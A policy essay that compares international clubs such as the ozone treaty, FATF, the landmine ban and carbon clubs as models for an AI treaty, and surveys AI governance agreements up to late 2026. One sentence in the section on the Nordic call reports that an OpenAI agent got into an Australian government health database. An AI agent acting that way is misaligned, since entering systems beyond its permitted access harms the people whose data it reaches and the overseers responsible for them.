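Making founding rules hard to change can reassure other states as well as serve the founders. John Ikenberry's *The Problem of Order*, about the settlements that follow major wars, argues that institutions let a leading state hold others to an order it likes but also restrain that state, so weaker states have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The same reasoning applies to an AI treaty. A government that gives up a lead in AI training will want to know that the other members can't vote to remove the limit the following year.

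Granting one exception also encourages demands for others. Norway had so few farms that exempting them would have cost the Community very little, as several officials said. France and the Netherlands still resisted, because members and other applicants would have demanded the same treatment. Allers concludes that insisting on existing rules protects the club from members unwilling to share its obligations, but makes it less able to absorb ideas for reform.

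Founders sometimes have their own reasons to make rules flexible. Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, asks why the European Monetary System let members adjust their exchange rates from time to time, even though this made its discipline easier to escape. Gruber suggests that leaving terms open keeps the losers from attacking the whole arrangement. The losers may include the founders' own successors at home. An American president who signed an AI treaty would have to consider what the next one might do with it.

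### What made reopening possible

| Founders' rule | What latecomers obtained | Why the founders gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to fishing waters | Exemptions near the coast, renewed since 1983 | They wanted all four applicants to join |
| Payments into the Community budget | A permanent British rebate, 11 years after entry | They needed Britain's vote to raise revenue |
| Limits on nuclear exports | An exemption for India, but no seat | The United States pressed for it |
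| Seats on the Basel Committee | 14 new members | The crisis had discredited a small club |
| The 1967 nuclear cut-off | Nothing | The recognised powers can refuse any change |

In most of these cases, the founders or their most powerful member wanted something from the latecomer, which gave it a chance to bargain. The latecomer usually got an exception or money, but the rule itself remained. Small states with nothing the founders need can expect less. China would have plenty to bargain with if it negotiated entry to an AI club of American allies, but Kenya would have very little.

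Bargaining also worked best when the rule was new. Allers notes that the six abandoned their negotiating position only on fish, where their own interests conflicted and four applicants pressed them jointly. The older farm policy, which rested on a careful compromise among the six, stayed almost intact.

### AI rules that would date quickly

The fishing rule became more important when national waters grew from 12 miles to 200. The effect of a computing threshold would change even without a legal change like that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, their cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to keep stopping models of the same capability. A single invention can shorten that time. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind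 today's language models, with about two years of ordinary progress.

If every member must approve each reduction, the member that gains most from delay decides how fast the cap falls. The club could avoid this by making reductions automatic. For example, the cap could fall threefold every year unless two-thirds of the members voted to stop it. More than a third of the members could then keep a cut in place, and in a club of two, either founder could do so alone. This schedule would be too harsh if progress slowed, so the members would need to agree on how to measure progress. Any member that found the cuts unbearable could still leave.

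If a club lets some states build what others may not, as Belfield's proposed allied project would, it also has to decide who counts as a recognised developer. The nuclear treaty's cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no state could win recognition by hurrying to test a bomb. A future cut-off for AI would start that kind of race, but a past one would soon leave capable states outside, because training costs fall much faster than the cost of building a bomb. It would be safer to attach duties such as inspection to frontier training, and to give no country a permanent privilege for having started early. The club can do this only if it limits everyone's training to a similar degree.

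Seats on the governing council raise the same problem, since Scher and colleagues would let the founders decide whether to expand their council. Under the IAEA's statute, the board instead chooses some of its members each year for being the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and within their regions. India has sat on that board since the agency began, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. An AI council could reserve seats for the members with the most computing capacity, worldwide and within each region, and reassign them every three years. To avoid rewarding a rush to build data centres, it could count only capacity that inspectors can see.

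A founding group could also reserve a seat for a particular outsider. For example, an allied club might reserve one for China, with the same voting rights as any founder. The seat would give China little influence if the allies had settled everything before it arrived, as the six did with fishing rules. The allies could hardly freeze their safety rules during years of entry talks, because the technology would keep changing. But they could make any rule adopted during the talks provisional, so that it lapsed a year after China's entry unless the enlarged membership confirmed it. That would give China leverage over those rules and give the allies a reason to consult it before writing them.

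Review clauses are easier to agree on, but weaker. The fishing review had force because the exemption expired on a fixed date, while the nuclear reviews lost most of their force when the parties made the treaty permanent. But letting a whole AI treaty expire would be dangerous. A state that expected to be ahead on the final day could refuse to renew it, and the others would start preparing to race well before then. Making the ban and the inspections permanent, and letting the thresholds, the lists of developers and the council seats expire every few years, would be safer. If members failed to renew a threshold, a stricter one would replace it. Governments that wanted a looser limit, including founders, would need the latecomers' votes by a known date.

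## Clubs outside Europe: ozone, money laundering, trade, landmines and carbon

The European clubs grew inside a union with its own court and market. Founders elsewhere had neither, so their clubs better indicate what an AI club could expect from states outside Europe. Five of these clubs dealt with ozone, money laundering, computer tariffs, landmines and carbon. For each, this section covers who founded it, whether the founders included the states that mattered most, what outsiders lost, what help members offered them, how fast membership grew, and whether anyone behaved differently as a result.

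### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. About two dozen governments signed the treaty in September 1987 and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. They included the United States, Japan and much of western Europe, so the first members accounted for most of the world's CFC consumption. China and India stayed out, and both expected to build many refrigerators.

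The ozone treaty restricted its members' trade with non-members. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* sets out the original schedule. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They then had to list products containing CFCs and stop importing those from non-members too. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export CFCs to non-members.

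Richer members could still export to non-members, but an accounting rule discouraged it. The Montreal Protocol defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, according to the treaty text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette. For example, a country with an allowance of 100 tonnes that made 120 and exported 20 would be within its limit if the buyer was a member, but would have consumed 120 tonnes and broken the treaty if the buyer was an outsider. An AI club could likewise count chips sold to outsiders against the seller's own allowance. Sellers would then have a reason to limit those sales even if the members could not agree on a ban.

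A non-member could avoid the trade limits if its records showed that it followed the rules. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* appears in a list of rulings on this exemption, one of which applied it to Colombia. A similar exemption would suit Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state.

Poorer members got ten extra years to meet the limits, provided their use stayed below 0.3 kilograms a person. China and India also wanted money. In 1990, members set up a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, about twenty years after the treaty took effect, every member of the United Nations had joined.

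Members can also update the rules. Since the early 1990s, they have been able to tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind all members without another round of ratification, so latecomers have a real say and no single state has a veto. Adding a new chemical is slower because each government has to ratify the change. UNEP's amended text shows that members extended the import ban to one group of chemicals after another as they added them.

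Members of the Montreal Protocol have ended about 99 percent of their use of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but substitutes made the cuts much easier. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had fought controls for years, but in 1988, when it was already developing replacements to sell, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that year that controls would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if nobody else acted. On those figures, the United States was a privileged group by itself and needed no penalty to take part.

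Countries could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators because substitutes existed. AI has no comparable substitute, so a country that accepts a training cap gives up the more capable models themselves. Cheating is also harder to detect, because air samples can reveal banned CFC emissions but not a hidden training run. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again.

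### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for preventing money laundering. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, created it in Paris in 1989. Its 16 original members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. Together they had the world's main financial centres. FATF is not based on a treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

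The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has put pressure on countries mainly by listing them publicly. In June 2000 it named 15 places it considered uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Bahamas, and told banks in member countries to take special care with customers there. Russia passed a money-laundering law in 2001, left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. Today FATF keeps a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a much shorter list of high-risk countries.

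FATF also puts its own members on the grey list, including Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. It can use this penalty both before and after a country joins, whereas the EU's conditions lost most of their force once a candidate had joined.

Estimates of what listing costs vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large fall in the money entering a listed country. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary of the research by the law firm White & Case, puts that fall at 7.6 percent of GDP on average. It also cites a study in which payments from abroad fell by up to 10 percent and another in which cross-border bank liabilities fell by about 16 percent. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* reports smaller losses, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. One of its methods compares flows just before and just after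 each announcement, which helps separate the effect of listing from other problems that often drive investors away from listed countries.

Banks do much of the enforcement themselves. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle American charges that included letting drug cartels launder money. Banks that fear a similar penalty ask more questions of customers in listed countries, or drop them. A list of states with lax AI oversight would work only if companies faced comparable consequences for doing business there.

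FATF has stayed fairly small, with 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through nine regional bodies. The IMF and the World Bank help poorer countries write the necessary laws and train officials. China joined FATF in 2007 and India in 2010, long after the founders wrote the first rules.

FATF has had much less effect on crime than on laws. In a 2022 review, it found that 76 percent of countries had put its recommendations into law satisfactorily, up from 36 percent in 2012. But only 9 percent were effective at ensuring officials could find out who really owned a company. In 2011, the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized less than 1 percent of laundered money.

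Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms followed the rules for a 2014 book. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients, and asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules better than firms in the United States, one of the club's founders.

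A government under pressure from an AI club could respond the same way, by passing a testing law and opening an oversight office without ever delaying the release of a dangerous model. Inspectors would have to check what happened to models that failed their tests.

### Tariffs on computers

The Information Technology Agreement removed tariffs on computers, chips, telephones and related goods. It started as a declaration at a WTO meeting in Singapore in December 1996. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) names 14 parties, counting the European Communities as one, that together accounted for well over 80 percent of world trade in these goods. China and India were not among them.

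The founders would go ahead only if participants accounted for about 90 percent of the trade by 1 April 1997. Several countries, including India and Malaysia, joined in the following months. *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997) records that by early April participants had approved 25 national schedules of tariff cuts, covering more than 92 percent of trade. Participants cut their tariffs in four equal steps, so a 12 percent tariff fell to 9 percent in July 1997 and reached zero in January 2000.

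WTO members that stayed out of the Information Technology Agreement still got its tariff cuts. *World Trade Organization (WTO) Information Technology Agreement (ITA)* explains that WTO rules require a member to offer its lowest ordinary tariff to every other member. Brazil never joined the agreement, yet it can sell computers to the participants duty-free while taxing the ones it imports.

The 90 percent condition made free-riding tolerable because it left little trade outside the agreement. Tariff cuts are also unusually easy to accept, since removing a tariff on computers makes them cheaper for a country's own firms. Restraint in AI training brings no such immediate benefit at home.

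The agreement grew from 29 participants, counting each EU state, to 70 on a later WTO page and 82 by 2020. According to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*, participants account for about 97 percent of trade in information technology products. China, the most important addition, had promised to join as part of its entry to the WTO in 2001. Several European clubs also gained their most important new member through a larger institution.

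The agreement has been slower to keep up with technology. The 1996 list includes word-processing machines, telephone answering machines and teleprinters. Participants could add products only by consensus, and for 18 years they added none. In 2015, over 50 of them agreed on another 201 products, with trade worth more than $1.3 trillion a year. Negotiations had been stuck until the United States and China settled their differences in November 2014. India stayed out, blaming the first agreement for damaging its electronics industry.

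If an AI agreement had a 90 percent condition, either the United States or China could stop it from starting. On the estimate quoted earlier, all states except China would together have only 85 percent of AI computing capacity. That is a serious drawback, even if the condition protects against free-riding, though a pact meant to prevent the worst accidents would need both powers anyway.

### Landmines

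The Mine Ban Convention is an example of willing states going ahead without the powerful ones. In 1996, governments negotiating by consensus could agree only to restrict anti-personnel landmines. Canada then invited any government that wanted a complete ban to help write one. The United States took part in the final talks but asked for exceptions, mainly for its mines in South Korea, and left when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

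The founders of the Mine Ban Treaty got a demanding agreement. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), members must stop using, making, storing and transferring antipersonnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Members that can must also support survivors and mine clearance in other countries.

The landmine treaty imposed no penalty on states that stayed out, and its benefits depended partly on one of those states, the United States. According to *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (Le Poidevin, 2025), the United States had provided a third of the world's funding for mine action. After it cut that funding, programmes closed in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe.

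The landmine treaty reached 166 members in 2025. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and most of the countries that once made them have stopped. The effect on non-members is harder to judge. Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book that the treaty changed what even the great powers considered acceptable. The United States, which is not a member, has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991. But it banned exports of them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot fully explain its restraint. In 2024 it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The Landmine Monitor (2025) reports extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, which are also not members.

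Russia's conduct also drove members away. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). All five cited the danger from Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The three Baltic states were out by the end of December, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. Finland and Poland had both taken the treaty seriously. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and Poland destroyed most of a similar stockpile before ratifying the treaty that year.

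The Mine Ban Treaty lets a state leave after six months' notice, but a state at war has to wait until the war ends. Ukraine, a member, announced in July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations instead. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful. At least 22 members expressed concern about the withdrawals, but none could impose a penalty.

A club of willing states without the leading AI powers could easily repeat this pattern. Its members might sincerely make their promises and keep them for years, then abandon them once a non-member's AI systems began to look like a military threat. The withdrawals suggest that this could happen even to states with no frontier developers, because a promise not to build something is easy to keep only while no neighbor is building it.

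### Carbon: the Climate Club

The G7 founded a Climate Club in December 2022, at Germany's urging. It has little in common with the club that Nordhaus designed, because outsiders pay no tariff. Germany described it as "open and inclusive" from the start, Euronews (2022) reported. Climate Club (2024) lists 38 members, including the United States but not China or India. By June 2025 there were 46, according to *Meeting in Bonn* (2025), from Germany's environment ministry, the Bundesumweltministerium.

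Members help poorer countries find investors and technology for cleaner industry, but promise very little themselves. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, they pledged to expand the market for low-emission steel and cement without setting a numerical target, though Argus reported that one might follow.

This seems to be typical. *Climate club politics*, Unger's 2026 review of 136 publications, found no existing climate club that uses tariffs. It cites a study of 93 climate alliances, few of which had concrete goals. Most members of an alliance to give up coal either had no coal power when they joined or had already phased out most of it. About 160 countries have promised to help cut methane emissions by 30 percent by 2030, but few have concrete plans to do so. These groups attract members easily because joining requires little change, and some are finding it harder to agree as they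 grow.

### Carbon: the EU's border charge

The EU has applied more pressure by acting alone. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has charged importers for the emissions from making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge is meant to stop production from moving to countries with looser rules. Importers pay less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home.

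For example, suppose a Turkish mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and the EU carbon price is $80 a tonne. Ignoring the free permits that reduce the charge for now, the importer owes the EU $160 per tonne of steel. If Türkiye introduces a carbon price of $30, the mill pays $60 at home and the importer owes the EU $100. The total is the same, but $60 now goes to Türkiye's government instead of the EU. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) calls the charge a unilateral version of a climate club for this reason.

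There is fairly good evidence that trading partners respond. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026) followed 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Since the European Commission previewed the charge in 2019, countries that depend more on selling the affected goods to the EU have been more likely to announce carbon pricing. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of an announcement by about 2 percent. Nearly all of the effect came from high-income and upper-middle-income countries, probably because poorer governments lack the staff and systems to run a carbon market.

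Türkiye's own documents support the finding. According to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2026), the government examined the border charge in its plan for adapting to EU climate policy and called for a domestic carbon price in response. Beaufils and Gallé (2026), in *Between Challenges and Opportunities*, credit the charge with a marked rise in Türkiye's ambitions, including a 2025 climate law and plans for an emissions market.

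Part of the result may have another explanation, because several of the most exposed countries, such as Türkiye, Serbia and Ukraine, are candidates for EU membership and would eventually have to adopt its carbon market anyway. An announcement also does not necessarily cut emissions. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 carbon prices were in force in May 2026, seven more than a year earlier. They covered just over 29 percent of emissions at an average of nearly $21 a tonne, far below the EU's price. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026) lists the newest as those of India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam.

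The charge is small. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, estimate that it adds 0.04 percent on average to the cost of a country's exports to the EU, and 1.2 percent at most. Nordhaus expected border taxes based on carbon content to put little pressure on outsiders, and for most countries he was right. The EU's charge still seems to have led some governments to price carbon themselves, because they then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. An AI club could do the same by charging for safety tests on imported AI services and waiving the charge if the supplier's own government had already tested them.

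Large countries outside the club are harder to bring in. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) describes a simulation with an EU carbon price of $100 a tonne. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would match the EU's policy, and the worldwide cut in emissions would rise from 399 million tonnes a year to 691 million. China would take part only if the price were below $20 a tonne. The United States would join in some versions of the simulation where the charge covers more goods.

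Europe's resolve has weakened under pressure from its farmers and manufacturers. The Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026), a report from Harvard and MIT, describes a special adjustment for fertiliser and a proposal to extend some companies' free permits from 2034 to 2038. Governments also disagree about which foreign policies should reduce the charge. MIT CEEPR (2026) describes a growing divide over whether carbon credits, which companies buy from projects that claim to cut emissions elsewhere, should count as a carbon price. If cheap credits count, a trading partner can avoid the charge without making its polluters pay much.

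Trading partners have pushed back as well. *Safeguarding the EU's CBAM to strengthen global partnerships*, by the climate think tank E3G, says the charge has damaged some bilateral relations, but that the EU eased tensions with India through a package of cooperation on carbon pricing. According to the Global Climate Policy Project, the EU also promised to give India any relief it gives another country.

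The border charge may also have helped to create a more balanced club. Brazil, China and the EU launched the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets in May 2026, and any state with a nationwide carbon price can join. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》* that by November it had 13 members and 34 observers, with South Korea and Indonesia the latest to join. China leads on technical work, Brazil on administration, and the EU on relations with outsiders.

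Members have agreed only to compare their systems and work on accounting and verification, not on a minimum price. Comparing systems can still narrow disputes. The Global Climate Policy Project finds that the gap between the EU's and China's carbon prices for steel is $75 a tonne on paper but about $35 once free permits and other rules are counted. Two AI powers could likewise compare how strict each country's testing is in practice before agreeing on any limit.

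### Comparing the five

| Case | Did the founders include the states that mattered most? | What outsiders lost | Help offered | Growth | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Most of them; China and India joined by 1992 | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Ten extra years and a fund | About 30 members to every state in 20 years | Use almost ended |
| Money laundering, 1989 | Yes, the main financial centres | Payments and investment, if listed | Advice and training | 16 members to 40; over 200 places accept the rules | Laws changed, with poor results |
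| Computer tariffs, 1996 | Most of them; China joined later | Nothing | Longer deadlines for some goods | 29 participants to 82 | Tariffs ended |
| Landmines, 1997 | No | Nothing | Money for clearance, much of it American | 122 signatories to 166 members, then five withdrawals | Members disarmed; Russia and Myanmar still use mines |
| Carbon, 2022 | Climate Club: not China or India. Border charge: the EU alone | Climate Club: nothing. Border charge: a small cost on some exports | Advice, investors and some finance | Climate Club: 7 members to 46 | Climate Club: little visible. Border charge: more carbon pricing |

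Membership grew in every case, including the three in which outsiders lost nothing by staying out. Growth is therefore a poor sign of success. The Climate Club added 39 members in under three years because joining requires so little, and the landmine treaty's growth stalled only when the remaining states were those with the strongest reasons to refuse.

The clubs that won over reluctant states either had something those states wanted or asked for something that became easy to give. The ozone treaty did both, and it also provided money for the poorest countries. FATF had leverage but could not easily check results, so it got countries to pass laws. The tariff agreement offered outsiders no reward for joining, but its obligations benefited the countries that accepted them. The landmine treaty offered Russia and the United States nothing they wanted, and its demands did not become easy for them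 to meet.

An AI club led by the United States could withhold chips, which would give it leverage like the ozone treaty's founders had. But its duties would be more like the landmine treaty's, at least for a rival that sees frontier AI as a military asset.

Five cases are too few to establish any of this, especially since they differ in at least six ways. The ozone treaty combined trade limits, a fund, long deadlines and cheap substitutes, so nobody can say which of these it could have done without. The largest economies helped found both clubs that imposed serious penalties, so we cannot separate the effect of the penalties from the influence of those states. All five cases also got far enough to become well known, so the sample leaves out efforts that failed earlier. Adding the nuclear and banking clubs would not help much. The United States helped found all seven except the landmine treaty,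 which leaves only one example of a treaty that willing states wrote without it.

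## The record of AI agreements to December 2026

The ozone treaty took about twenty years to bring in every UN member. The oldest declaration on the dangers of frontier AI is three years old, and several of the agreements below are less than three months old. We can already see who signed what, and usually whether signing obliged them to behave differently, but it will take longer to find out whether they keep their word.

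### Four summits

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called it a major diplomatic achievement to have China, Brazil, India and Indonesia sign alongside the United States and the EU.

China's place at the Bletchley summit was awkward. Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, argued that nobody should expect China to keep a promise made there. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended on both days, but the hosts left them out of a public meeting on security risks. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they would cooperate on research. This promise was easy to keep because it did not require them to test a model or report an accident.

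Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Seoul and New Delhi, but the subject also changed. In Seoul, ministers discussed thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. The New Delhi text was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and it relied on voluntary schemes. The United States and China have also each stayed out of a text that the other signed, so whether a state signs one year is a poor guide to whether it will sign the next.

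Companies changed their conduct more than governments did. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, so the promise added little for them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early 2025, and the approaching deadline may have prompted them.

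### The institutes that test models

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the public bodies that test AI models. The nine were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. Belfield's plan for an allied club would turn this network into an international agency.

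The International Network of AI Safety Institutes and two of its member institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members. Governments can work on measurement without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which probably helped to keep the United States in. But members do not have to act on what the tests find.

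The members do have a club good, since they share testing methods and some of their institutes examine models before release. To take part, a state needs a capable institute of its own, which requires money and skilled staff. So far, though, members have shown more interest in sharing their methods widely than in using them as a reward.

### A treaty and a law

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel, the EU, Norway and five smaller European states signed on the first day. Later signatories included Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay, and the total had reached 17 by the end of 2025. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, but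 it had not received these by the end of 2025.

The treaty requires members to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and each member decides how to apply it to private companies. It does not cap training or require tests for catastrophic risks, so a state with good human rights law might have little to change.

The entry rule of the Council of Europe's AI convention favours the states that wrote it. Eleven countries outside the Council helped draft the convention and could sign freely. Any other non-member country, including China, needs the consent of every existing party to join.

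The EU's AI Act is stricter. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. A company that trained its model with over 10^25 FLOP must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The EU can also withhold access to its market, so the law affects American and Chinese companies even though their governments have not agreed to it, much as the EU's carbon charge affects foreign steelmakers.

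But the duties depend on a company putting its model on the European market. A developer can largely avoid them by using its strongest model only inside its own laboratories abroad, where an accident during training would happen.

### The democracies' partnership and China's organisation

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a club of mostly advanced economies, grew from 15 founding members in 2020 to 44 after it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. Much of that growth came from the merger, and several European clubs also gained many of their members when a larger institution absorbed them. Members of the partnership support joint research and accept the OECD's non-binding principles.

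China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It is meant for every state, especially developing ones, so the founding group could be very large. China could reward members with cheap computing, training for officials and help in using its models. Access to the models would be a weak reward, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of them. The proposal stresses development and sovereignty, so a government could join without restraining its AI developers. The organisation's short history does not yet show whether China would use it to negotiate safety rules.

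### The Nordic call

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland published an appeal. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
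2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes a capability threshold.

Twenty-two leaders signed at launch. One was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and the others represented 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The appeal stayed open for others to sign. A day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the count as 21 countries and the Commission.

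Neither the United States nor China signed, and Britain, France and Japan were not on the launch list either. Like the landmine treaty, the Call began with a group of willing states, but this group has achieved much less so far. The landmine treaty required its members to destroy their stocks, whereas the Call's signatories mostly ask others to act. Their first demand is addressed to companies, and few of the leading ones are based in these countries. Companies cannot make testing mandatory for themselves, and the signatories do not promise to pass laws that would. The AI Act already covers much of what the Call asks for in the eight EU members on the list.

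Some of the signatories could apply pressure, since the Netherlands is home to ASML and Germany supplies the optics for its chipmaking machines. The Call does not mention using either as leverage. The third demand would matter far more than the rest if it led to an institution with powers of verification, but the signatories have committed only to exploring one. We can infer little about growth from one new country in a day.

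The appeal came at a time of unusual interest in AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September, France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had signed the Call two days before, but the United States, which has jurisdiction over OpenAI, had not.

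### The Paris Declaration

France hosted the next attempt on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It also adds verification to the areas where the signatories want quick results.

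The declaration is more specific than the Call. Governments and developers promise to work on a common way of evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which the AI Act largely does not cover.

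Several of the promises are loosely worded, however. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore sign without changing anything, either because it already lets outsiders test its models or because it decides that testing would be inappropriate. The signatories also agree to explore whether a new mechanism for incident reports would help.

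Five of the nine states had signed the Call at its launch, and the two lists together name 24 countries. The more demanding text attracted fewer than half as many countries, as the trade-off between breadth and depth would predict. But this is weak evidence for the trade-off, because the two appeals had different hosts and occasions, and the second also sought signatures from companies.

Those countries have more leverage than the Call's signatories had. Japan is a major supplier of chipmaking equipment and materials, so the Paris list includes two of the five chip producers that Belfield's agreement relies on. The declaration contains no threat to withhold anything. Its best chance of influencing the United States is through the American companies that signed, although Google and Meta did not.

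Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed a statement on AI that creates no legal obligations. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers shared testing practice, computing, defence and ways for the two countries' diplomatic initiatives to support each other. In 2027 Norway will chair digital cooperation among the eight Nordic and Baltic states. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the safety of frontier AI will be its main priority. Six of the eight states signed the Call at launch.

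The Paris Declaration is less than a month old, so it is too early to judge. A fair test would be whether the repository exists in a year and contains any results that embarrassed the company concerned.

### What Washington has accepted

At the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against letting talks on AI "drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The American government has nonetheless accepted much in other forms.

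In early September, the United States and China both accepted G20 principles on AI. The G20, a forum of large economies that the United States chaired in 2026, works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Washington was rejecting global governance within weeks, so the principles can hardly have committed it to any outside oversight.

The United States has gone further with its own companies. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a June 2026 executive order that rejects compulsory licensing. Under a voluntary scheme, developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. GCSP finds Chinese practice moving the same way, since the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the consultancy Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release.

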